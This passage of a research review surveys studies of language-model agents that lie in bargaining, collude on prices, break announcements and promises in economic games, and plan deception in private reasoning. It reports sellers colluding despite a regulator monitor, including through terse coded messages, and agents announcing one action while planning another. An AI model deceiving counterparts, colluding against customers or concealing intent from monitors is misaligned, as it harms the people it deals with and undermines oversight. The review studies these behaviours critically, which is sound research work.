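Other bargaining studies keep the messages and vary something else. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies how much agents learn about each other's values. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares models and prompting methods in scenarios from business school courses, where agents exchange free text for up to six rounds. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96% of the possible surplus, pairs of business students 87%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75%. When different models negotiated with each other in three other scenarios, the models' deal rates ranged from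 79% to 96.5%. All of these agents could talk, so the results don't measure how much of the surplus the talk created.

### False claims about private values

In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, like the buyer with the $90 limit in the example above. But high-demand buyers rarely did so in their messages. A classifier model labeled them as posing as the other type in 4.0% of their messages on average, compared with 1.4% for low-demand buyers. Almost half of the messages from each type withheld whether demand was high or low. When the classifier was also given the buyers' private reasoning, it found posing in 13.8% of high-demand buyers' turns and 1.3% of low-demand buyers' turns.

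Across buyers and sellers, it flagged invented constraints in 9.4% of turns and false claims that an offer was final in 0.7%. Liang and Xu treat these labels as exploratory because no human validated them.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found more evasion than outright lying. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 320 times over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, and the agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition.

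In some negotiations, one side knew both price limits and the other knew only its own. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Average ratings were between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the rating for claims that are misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

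This evasiveness did not help. Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit got 58% to 70% of the surplus from sellers who knew the buyer's limit, and uninformed sellers got 62% to 68% from informed buyers. Theory predicts that the informed side should get more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded too much in response to the other side's ambitious opening offers. In one passage they instead attribute the uninformed side's concessions to credulity, but that doesn't fit the results, since the uninformed side got the larger share.

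They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its bargaining profit. Training it for one role shifted prices strongly in its favor and lowered its honesty ratings. Training it to play both roles against itself led to fewer deals and a smaller total surplus. In one example from that version, the offers became much more aggressive, but the messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training. Better bargaining results therefore don't necessarily come from more persuasive talk.

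How often models lie may depend on what they are negotiating. Zhu and colleagues used a judge model to identify lies, and overall lie rates varied widely between models, from about 11% for Grok 4, for example, to about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% when only the price was at stake. For o4-mini, the rates were 6% and 47%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies more on stories that the other side can't check. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also reports that some models invented alternative offers, o4-mini most of all.

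Models that lied more than their opponents got slightly more of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points per standard deviation of difference in lying. This is a correlation, so the lying may not have caused the gain.

### When sellers can message each other

Sellers face a social dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the others. If talk helps sellers cooperate, buyers pay higher prices, so a higher cooperation rate is bad for everyone else in the market.

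Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested the effect of messages between sellers in a simulated metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all GPT-4.1 agents. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Over 30 rounds, agents posted prices at which they would buy or sell one lot, and the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Sellers could also send each other a message every round in ten sessions, but not in another ten. In further sessions with messages, Agrawal and colleagues warned sellers that a regulator was monitoring them, or gave them a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins.

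| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |

Trade prices averaged $2.81 higher with messages, but the intervals overlap. A judge model also found more intent to coordinate in the sellers' private reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues count prices above $90 as higher than competitive. That threshold is a convention, because any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand when five buyers and five sellers trade one lot each.

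Total profit was lower with messages, probably because sellers held out for high prices and sold less. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they sold about 43 lots with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. On these rough figures, buyers' combined gains fell from about $980 to $410. If so, cooperation among the sellers hurt both sides of the market. But the fall in profit is uncertain, because GPT-4.1 sellers made $603 in another set of sessions with messages, where some of the buyers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents.

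The chief executive's note raised prices about twice as much as the message channel did. Monitoring lowered prices, and sellers caught colluding could then send only five characters per message. Some still tried to collude, using messages such as "wait".

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure whether sellers kept to agreed prices. Asking prices became more alike over time when sellers could talk, but sellers could also see and copy each other's prices directly. Models can also keep prices high without messages. Agrawal and colleagues cite *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) as finding prices 30% to 40% above the competitive level, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports high prices even when the cheapest seller wins every sale.

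Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. In one of the broken price agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

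The drinks cost $1.50 each, so the one-cent price cut reduced the margin from 65 cents to 64. The cut would triple GPT-5.6 Sol's sales if every customer chose the cheapest machine. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the most money. Without knowing how many agreements it made, we can't calculate the share it broke. These accounts also don't compare the results with a version of the simulation without email.

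Breaking a price agreement betrays the other sellers but helps customers, so a broken promise isn't always a loss for everyone else. The same caution applies to Shi and colleagues' matrix games, where models broke their assigned announcements in 56.6% of cases.

### Promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private before moving. These negotiations don't bind later moves, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measured how often models broke their promises, using eight games per model. A judge model identified the promises, which counted as broken if the player violated them directly or indirectly or failed to act on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises and Kimi K2 the largest. The promises broken most often were those to support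 another player or join an attack.

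## Do models keep an announcement assigned to them in a single game?

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues used announcements that name an action in a simple game, so software can compare the announcement with the choice. In Diplomacy, a judge model has to decide what counts as a promise and whether a player broke it. They tested nine models in groups of three, four and five players. The games were the Volunteer's Dilemma, the Diner's Dilemma, El Farol Bar, the Weakest Link, the fishing commons and a public goods game with 5 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.5.

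The researchers assigned the announcements in the prompt, where they also told the model to maximize its payout and asked for an action and brief reasoning. They tested every possible announcement by the model with every count, total or minimum of the others' announcements that could affect its payoff, for a total of 756 cases per model. Each model answered each case five times, and its most common answer counted as its choice.

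On average, models departed from their assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate hardly changed with group size, and in the three games with two options it stayed fairly stable in groups of up to ten.

### Who gains from a broken announcement

Let *a* be the model's announcement, *b* the other players' announcements and *u* the model's payoff. The most it can gain by deviating is

max over *a*′ of *u*(*a*′, *b*) − *u*(*a*, *b*),

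where *a*′ is any action open to it. The formula assumes that everyone else does what they announced. Shi and colleagues then classify each broken announcement by how the chosen action changes the model's payoff and the group's outcome, again assuming that the others keep their word.

| Class | Model's payoff | Group's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Same or better |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse |
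| Altruistic | Same or lower | Better |
| Sabotaging | Same or lower | Same or worse |

Suppose three players in the public goods game each announce that they will contribute 5 tokens. If all three do, the pot of 15 grows to 22.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one model contributes nothing instead, it keeps its 5 tokens and gets another 5 from the pot, which is 2.5 more than it would have had by keeping its announcement. This deviation is selfish because the model gains while the group's outcome, which in this game is the total contribution, falls from 15 to 10.

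Now suppose that the model and one of the two other players announce that they will volunteer in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The model gets 0 if it keeps its word, and 1 if it breaks its word but the other player still volunteers and prevents the disaster. The group's outcome here is whether anyone volunteers, so breaking its word then counts as win-win, although nobody else gains. It is also risky, because all three players get −5 if the other volunteer reasons in the same way.

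The published rates average about 29 percentage points for win-win deviations, 16 for selfish ones, 9 for sabotage and 3 for altruism. Selfish deviations, in which a model breaks its announcement for its own gain at the group's expense, therefore make up a little over a quarter of the total.

By definition, the sabotaging class also includes deviations that change nothing, such as catching 5 fish instead of 2 when the lake will collapse anyway. A worked example in the paper leaves such cases out, but the published rates seem to include them, because the rates for the four classes add up to the overall rate. The fishing results also contain an error. They list up to 7% selfish deviations in groups of four, which the rules make impossible because a player whose extra catch collapses the lake earns nothing.

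### Rates when there is something to gain

A model that has announced the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma can't deviate selfishly, because switching to the cheap dish, its only alternative, would lower its own payoff. Selfish deviations are possible in half the cases in that game, five sixths of the public goods cases and none of the Volunteer's Dilemma cases. A selfish rate of 50% therefore means that a model deviated selfishly whenever it could in the Diner's Dilemma, but in only 60% of the cases where it could in the public goods game.

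To allow for this, Shi and colleagues calculate an exploitation rate for each class, which is the number of deviations in the class divided by the number of cases in which at least one such deviation was possible. The average rates are 72.9% for win-win deviations, 38.4% for selfish ones, 27.7% for altruistic ones and 19.3% for sabotaging ones. They conclude that most models are more willing to take a harmless gain than to gain at others' expense.

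The results for individual games don't support that conclusion. The table shows exploitation rates calculated from the published results and averaged over the three group sizes. It omits the fishing game because of the error in that game's results.

| Model | Volunteer's Dilemma, win-win | El Farol Bar, win-win | Weakest Link, win-win | Diner's Dilemma, selfish | Public goods, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
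| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 100% | 60% | 74% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81% | 100% | 72% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 45% |
| Qwen3-30B | 26% | 100% | 4% | 41% | 0% |
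| Average | 69% | 96% | 69% | 76% | 66% |

In the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game, models can gain only at the group's expense, and they usually did. The overall selfish average is probably lower because it includes games in which the selfish option is second best. Suppose a model in the Weakest Link announced an effort of 5 and the lowest other announcement was 2. Keeping its word would earn it −4, dropping to 1 would earn it 1 and hurt the group, and dropping to 2 would earn it 2 and hurt nobody. A purely self-interested model would choose 2, and the calculation would count this as passing up a selfish opportunity.

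Keeping an announcement isn't always good for the group. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the public goods game, even though this usually lowered its own payoff. It also kept nearly all of them in the Weakest Link, including low ones, when exceeding them would have benefited everyone.

### Did the models simply ignore the announcement?

The experiment pairs each situation with every announcement the model could have made. If a model ignores its assigned announcement and decides only from the rules and the other players' announcements, its choice will match the assigned announcement one time in two when there are two options and one time in six when there are six. It will therefore appear to break 50% of its announcements in the two-option games and 83% in the six-option games, or 66.7% across the six games.

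GPT-5-mini broke its assigned announcement 66.7% of the time in all three group sizes, with a rate of 50% in every two-option game and 83% in every six-option game. These are the rates we should expect from a model that ignores the announcement. GPT-5 (63.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash (68.2%) were also close to this overall benchmark. The nine-model average of 56.6% is below it, so the models kept their assigned announcements somewhat more often than they would have by ignoring them, and the average is not evidence of a strong tendency to break promises.

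Some models clearly responded to the announcement. In the public goods game, a model that ignored it would deviate in 83% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated in 46%, Llama-3.3-70B in 37% and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 29%. They may have been keeping their word, or just influenced by a number in the prompt. In El Farol Bar, Claude deviated in 97% of cases, far more than the 50% expected if it had ignored the announcement. About half of those deviations would have lowered its score if the others had kept their word, so they are hard to explain as simple profit-seeking.

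Some assigned announcements were also foolish to keep. In one fishing case, the model was assigned an announcement of 2 fish, while the other two players had announced 8 in total. The lake collapses if the group catches more than 9, so keeping the announcement destroys the lake, and catching 1 fish saves it. The experiment weights such cases the same as those in which keeping the announcement makes sense.

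If models chose their own announcements, they would make some much more often than others. A model that never contributes in the public goods game would break every announcement if it always promised 5 tokens, and none if it always announced zero. The average over all possible announcements therefore doesn't estimate how often a model would break its word in practice.

Models may also have misread the situation. In one explanation of a fishing decision, Qwen3-30B wrote that the other agents had "already caught 8 fish", although they had only announced how much they would catch. A model that mistakes an announcement for a completed catch isn't deciding whether to trust cheap talk.

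Shi and colleagues argue that assigning announcements separates the decision to deviate from the decision about what to announce, so a model's skill at composing announcements can't affect the comparison. This is a good reason to use assigned announcements when comparing models. They also argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own. This argument is less convincing, because a model that writes its own announcement can announce the action it plans to take. In their later work on repeated games, Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements, noting that assigned ones can't show whether a deviation was planned.

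### What the models wrote about breaking their word

Shi and colleagues also examined whether models recognized that they were departing from an announcement. They had GPT-5.1 score the reasoning in all 20,428 individual answers that departed from one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Level | What the reasoning contains | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | A mention of the announcement, but not of departing from it | 4.3% |
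| 3 | Neutral acknowledgment of a change, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
| 4 | Explicit terms such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategic reasoning, for example that others might also deviate | 11.5% |

The paper reports that in the majority of models, most promise-breaking occurs without "verbalized awareness". This holds for every model if level 3, which the paper labels implicit awareness, counts as unaware. If only levels 1 and 2 count, they make up 54% of the answers overall but a majority for only four of the nine models: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Without the two small GPT-5 models, the overall share falls to 42%. Explicit talk of lying or breaking a promise was certainly rare.

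If a model's reasoning doesn't mention the announcement, that is only weak evidence about what influenced its choice. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the published examples are a few sentences long at most. A model might leave out the announcement because it had no effect, or because departing from it seemed too obvious to discuss. Some companies also filter the reasoning they release. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but their abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes agents as acting "without recognizing that they are breaking promises".

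The evidence that a model ignores its announcement is strongest for GPT-5-mini. It didn't mention the announcement in 83% of the scored answers, and its choices match those of a model that ignores the announcement.

The scores are also uncertain, because they come from a single judge model and Shi and colleagues report no human check. In their example for level 2, Qwen3-30B argues for keeping its promise to catch no fish and concludes that zero is best, but the data record a catch of 5. Either the model contradicted itself or something went wrong in recording its choice.

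High scores don't prove that a model planned to deceive. In an answer at level 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it had announced zero "to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had chosen that announcement, so the model invented the motive afterward.

### When the model writes the message itself

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had each of 18 models privately choose A or B, then write its own message to another player, who would choose next. Because the model had already chosen, a false message was a lie about that choice, not a broken promise. Taylor and Bergen never suggested lying in the prompt, but they did tell the model to earn as many points for itself as possible.

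The main game was Matching Pennies, in which the model scores 20 points if the two choices match and the other player scores 20 if they differ. A model that has chosen A gains by claiming to have chosen B, because a player who believes the claim will choose A. Taylor and Bergen played this game 144 times with each model and repeated it with small changes.

- When every outcome was worth zero, 11 of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly less often.
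- When the other player had already chosen, so that a lie could achieve nothing, 11 models again did so less often.
- When the prompt added that lying is morally wrong, eight models did so less often.

Llama 3 70B misreported its choice in 71 of the 144 standard games, but in only 25 when the other player had already chosen. The moral reminder reduced Llama's count only to 58, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 23 to zero. These models sent fewer false messages when lying was useless, so they weren't just mismatching words and actions at random.

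The models were less sensitive to the difference between competition and coordination. Only four misreported significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a Stag Hunt. When models did misreport in the Stag Hunt, they usually claimed to have chosen the stag after choosing the safe option (244 games), rather than claiming the safe option after choosing the stag (66 games). This is the behavior Aumann warned about, in a game where players choose before they speak.

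Taylor and Bergen could examine the reasoning of four of the models. The reasoning was longer before false messages, but the evidence was mixed on whether it contained more words such as "mislead" or "trick". Models can therefore send false messages without much explicit talk of deception, which is another reason to interpret the low scores on Shi and colleagues' scale cautiously.

### When breaking one's word means breaking a contract

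*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set-up in which players exchanged no messages. Nine models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated public goods game, either in a neutral version or in stories that presented defection as wrong because it violated users' privacy, harmed the environment or broke a contract. In the contract story, the prompt told the model that it had signed an agreement to report its earnings truthfully and share them with a partner. The rules did not penalize a partner who broke the agreement alone, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the pair's total earnings fell to 60 if both broke it.

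All nine models cooperated more in the stories than in the neutral games. GPT-4o's average rose from 20% to 68%, but Qwen3-235B's rose only from 0% to 8%. The contract had the largest effect for most models. The table shows average cooperation across the nine models when their partner always cooperated and they faced no risk of bankruptcy.

| Game | Neutral version | Contract version |
|---|---|---|
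| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12% | 48% |
| Public goods | 37% | 100% |

DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B honored the contract fully in the public goods game and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt may make defection seem legitimate by listing "Report zero earnings" as an option. The high rate in the public goods game is striking because the partners only pool and divide what they report, so the models can't have been reporting honestly to increase the group's total earnings.

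Qwen3-235B treated an assigned announcement very differently from an assigned contract, although experimenters invented both. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, it broke every announcement that it could profit from breaking. In Backmann and colleagues' experiment, where the prompt said "you" had signed a contract, it reported all of its earnings to a partner who did the same, but only 17% to a partner who reported nothing. The idea of a contract may explain part of the difference between the studies, but the instructions also differed. Shi and colleagues told models to maximize their payout in a single game, while Backmann and colleagues gave them no goal and had them play repeatedly.

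## Do agents keep the promises they make themselves over repeated rounds?

An agent that breaks an announcement it wrote reveals more than one that breaks an announcement researchers assigned, because it could have announced what it meant to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own announcements in the same six games. For each combination of model and game, they ran 20 ten-round trials with groups of five copies of the model, giving 1,000 decisions. They also ran mixed groups, where the outcome depends on how the models treat each other's announcements.

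### Counting planned deviations

In each round, every agent writes a private plan, which includes how it will react to the other announcements. The agents then announce in turn, choose their actions and rate each other from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). The share of planned deviations is

(decisions where announcement ≠ plan and action ≠ announcement) / (decisions where action ≠ announcement).

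Suppose the five agents do the following in one round of the Diner's Dilemma:

| Agent | Plan | Announcement | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned deviation |
| 2 | Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned deviation |
| 3 | Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Unplanned deviation |
| 4 | Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Announcement kept |
| 5 | Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Announcement kept |

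Three of the five agents did not act as they had announced, so the promise-breaking rate is 60%. Two of those three had planned to deviate, so 67% of the deviations were planned. Agent 4 planned to mislead the others but kept its word, so its behavior does not count as a deviation in either figure.

In the three games where agents choose a number, the formula is looser than its description, so the planned shares may be somewhat too high.

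### The same model can be honest in one game and not in another

The table shows promise-breaking rates, with the share of planned deviations in parentheses.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (74%) |
| Fishing commons | 74.2% (54%) | 10.1% (28%) | 53.8% (89%) |
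| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4%) | 65.7% (87%) | 61.9% (44%) |
| Public goods | 25.5% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) | 19.8% (92%) |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% (76%) | 25.0% (75%) | 0% (no deviations) |

Claude's promise-breaking rates ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT-5.2's from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama's from about 10% to 98.6%. These ranges are too wide for a single rate to describe any of the models well.

Agents rarely broke their promises in the Weakest Link, which fits the theory that an announcement is worth keeping in that game if others believe it. Claude's agents always announced the maximum effort of 5 and kept their word, which earned them the highest possible payoff. GPT-5.2's agents were also mostly honest, but averaged only 0.62 points out of a possible 5.

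### How promise-breaking changed over ten rounds

Averaged over all 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke 70% of their announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth. Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns:

| Pattern | Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
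| Stays high | Llama, El Farol Bar | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Falls quickly | Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Falls quickly | GPT-5.2, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Falls gradually | Claude, fishing commons | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Falls gradually | Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Rises | GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

They call the last of these the only case in which promise-breaking increased. But Llama's rate in the same game fell from 98% in the first round to 41% in the second, then rose to 70% in the tenth. They suggest that GPT-5.2 learned to leave the volunteering to others. If so, this didn't help its agents, whose average score fell from −0.12 points in the first round to −0.79 over the other nine because rounds with no volunteer became more common.

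The high rates in the first round may be partly because the published prompts don't mention further rounds. An agent learns that a round has ended when it rates the others, and it sees those ratings when it next makes a plan, but at the start it has no stated reason to protect its reputation. The experiment therefore shows how agents respond to what has already happened, but is weaker evidence of whether the prospect of future rounds makes them keep their word.

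### When breaking a promise means cooperating

Claude's rate of broken promises in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% to 6% because its agents began announcing their defections, not because they cooperated more. In the first round, they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Afterward, they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. They earned 2 points each in almost every round, which is the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

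Llama's agents did the opposite. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they broke their word and cooperated.

| Model | Usual announcement | Usual order | Promise-breaking | Average payoff | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Cheap | Expensive | 96.7% | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Claude, round 1 | Cheap | Expensive | 100% | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| Claude, rounds 2–10 | Expensive | Expensive | 19% | 2.00 | 2.8 |
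| Llama | Expensive | Cheap | 98.4% | 2.99 | 1.1 |

Judging by their payoffs, Llama's agents ordered the expensive dish only about five times in 1,000 decisions, yet they gave each other almost the lowest possible trust scores. Claude's agents came to trust each other more but didn't earn more. The trust scores seem to reflect whether announcements were accurate, not whether agents treated each other well.

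It is unclear why Llama's agents behaved this way. They did something similar in the El Farol Bar, where they nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed home. Their payoffs imply that an agent went only once in 1,000 decisions. Two of the five could have gone every round and earned 10 points each, so the group missed almost all of the possible gain. Perhaps each agent was trying to deter the others from going, or perhaps the model was bad at connecting its announcements to its actions.

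In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, promise-breaking hurt everyone. Every Llama agent scored −5, which happens only if nobody volunteers. Since 98% of them broke their announcements, nearly all must have announced that they would volunteer. Claude's agents also all scored −5, though 60% had announced that they would volunteer.

The public goods game shows why a falling promise-breaking rate is hard to interpret without payoffs. With 5 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.5, a group's average payoff equals 5 plus half its average contribution. This lets us work out how much the agents contributed:

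| Model | Promise-breaking, rounds 1 and 10 | Average contribution, rounds 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 5% | 0.2 → 0.1 tokens |
| Claude | 100% → 8% | 0 → 2.1 tokens |
| Llama | 89% → 90% | 2.0 → 0.4 tokens |

GPT-5.2's and Claude's agents both became much more honest, but only Claude's became more cooperative. GPT-5.2's agents eventually announced that they would contribute almost nothing, and did as they said. Llama's agents contributed the most in the first round while breaking nearly all of their announcements.

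### Were the broken promises planned?

Shi and colleagues conclude that most broken announcements were planned. Across all the same-model groups, 79% of them met the paper's definition of planned. The share was close to 100% in the three combinations with the highest promise-breaking rates. All three involved two-option games, where the problem with the formula doesn't arise.

They name GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, with 4% of its deviations planned. But the share was also below half for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma and Llama in the fishing commons. They call these unplanned deviations impulsive, which may be misleading. An agent that announces early that it will go to the bar, then hears three others announce the same, has a good reason to stay home.

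An agent's announcement can also differ from its plan without any intent to deceive. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's announcement differed from its plan in about 20% of decisions, but it nearly always did what it had announced. It may have changed its plan in response to messages from the agents before it.

The prompts could also have encouraged agents to plan one thing and announce another. The planning prompt includes an instruction to maximize the agent's outcome and an assurance that the plan will stay private, followed by separate questions about what the agent plans to do and what it will say in public. An agent that intends to be honest has to give the same answer to both questions, so asking both may suggest that the answers should differ.

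A model that has written "announce cheap, order expensive" may follow that plan because its later prompts include it. In the final prompt, the agent is asked for its "ACTUAL action" and told that this choice is private and determines its "real payoff". This wording also suggests that the announcement need not be true.

This objection is limited, because the same questions produced no broken announcements from Claude in the Weakest Link and few from Llama in the fishing commons. The prompts don't force agents to lie, but they could still make lying more common where agents have something to gain from it. Testing this would require running the same games without the planning stage, or asking agents only what they intend to do and not showing them their answer again.

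An agent's written plan may not reflect what produces its action, so Shi and colleagues call their measure self-reported premeditation. They also warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. A plan to deceive that an agent writes down and then carries out is still useful evidence, because someone monitoring the plans could have predicted the broken announcement.

In an earlier experiment, *Effect of Private Deliberation*, Poje, Brcic and colleagues (2024) asked for deception much more directly. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents play five repeated two-player games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt. A "private" agent could hide part of its reasoning from its opponent, while a "public" agent had to share everything it wrote. The private agent did at least as well as the public one overall, and better in competitive games.

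But the prompt told the private agent to outsmart its opponent, and its hidden reasoning included a step for developing a deception strategy. Unlike the public agent, it also had to think through both options step by step. The experiment therefore can't show that privacy alone leads models to deceive, or that the higher scores came from deception rather than extra reasoning. Shi and colleagues' prompts are much more neutral, since they never tell agents to mislead anyone.

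### Other measurements of promise-keeping

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports much less promise-breaking in a 20-round public goods game with five agents. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its promises across the experiments, far more than any of the other five models. As in Shi and colleagues' games, the prompt told agents to maximize their own earnings, so this instruction alone doesn't produce very high rates of promise-breaking.

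Other differences make the comparison hard. Agents wrote their reasoning, message and contribution in a single reply, so they couldn't change their minds after reading the other messages from that round. The researchers counted a promise as broken only if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%, while Shi and colleagues counted any difference. The models also differed, and in many of the games a manager could punish agents.

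How the manager punished agents seemed to slightly affect how often they broke their promises. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none. When punished agents weren't told who had punished them or why, these three models broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. Qwen broke about 21% either way. Each condition had only five games, so the small increases could be noise.

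Agents were much less reliable in private deals, such as a reward in return for a vote in the election for manager. They fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. Voters broke 39% of these deals, and managers broke 33%. A model that does what it says in public messages may therefore still break private deals.

Agents kept promises of restraint more reliably in Chupilkin's war game, at least for Claude Sonnet. Its agents never attacked in the games with messages, so they must have kept every promise not to. Chupilkin describes how agents cited earlier peaceful rounds in their messages as a reason to continue, so that past behavior made the announcements more credible. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a collection of tests for language-model agents, also measures promise-keeping, retaliation and forgiveness in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

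### Do agents cooperate after they apologize?

An apology often contains a promise to behave differently. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 agents follow through. Each model played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy of itself. In the standard version, each agent got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and its partner got 10. Two other versions raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and one of them also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5.

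The researchers told the agents what had supposedly happened in a round they hadn't played, and in most trials also described an earlier round. Each agent then decided whether to apologize, in at most 30 words. After seeing each other's decisions and messages, both agents chose whether to cooperate. The main experiment had 8,160 of these trials.

The table shows how often each side cooperated after an agent had apologized.

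| Model | After exploiting a cooperator: agent / partner | After mutual defection: agent / partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 46% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% / 76% | 79% / 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% / 21% | 49% / 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually cooperated after apologizing, but they apologized after almost every defection, so there are too few cases without an apology for a useful comparison. After exploiting a partner, Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it apologized and 41% if it didn't. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% if it didn't.

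These differences don't show that apologizing changed how often agents cooperated. The agents chose whether to apologize, so whatever made Claude more likely to apologize could also have made it more likely to cooperate.

Whether an agent could gain by defecting and then apologizing depends on its partner's response. In the standard version, exploiting a cooperator saves the defector 2 points. If the defector cooperates in the next round and its partner cooperates with probability *f*, the defector's expected penalty in that round is 2*f* + 10(1 − *f*), which is 8(1 − *f*) more than under mutual cooperation. Exploitation therefore lowers the defector's total penalty over the two rounds only if *f* is above 75%. The partners of GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated less often than that, although their rates in the table are averages over all three versions.

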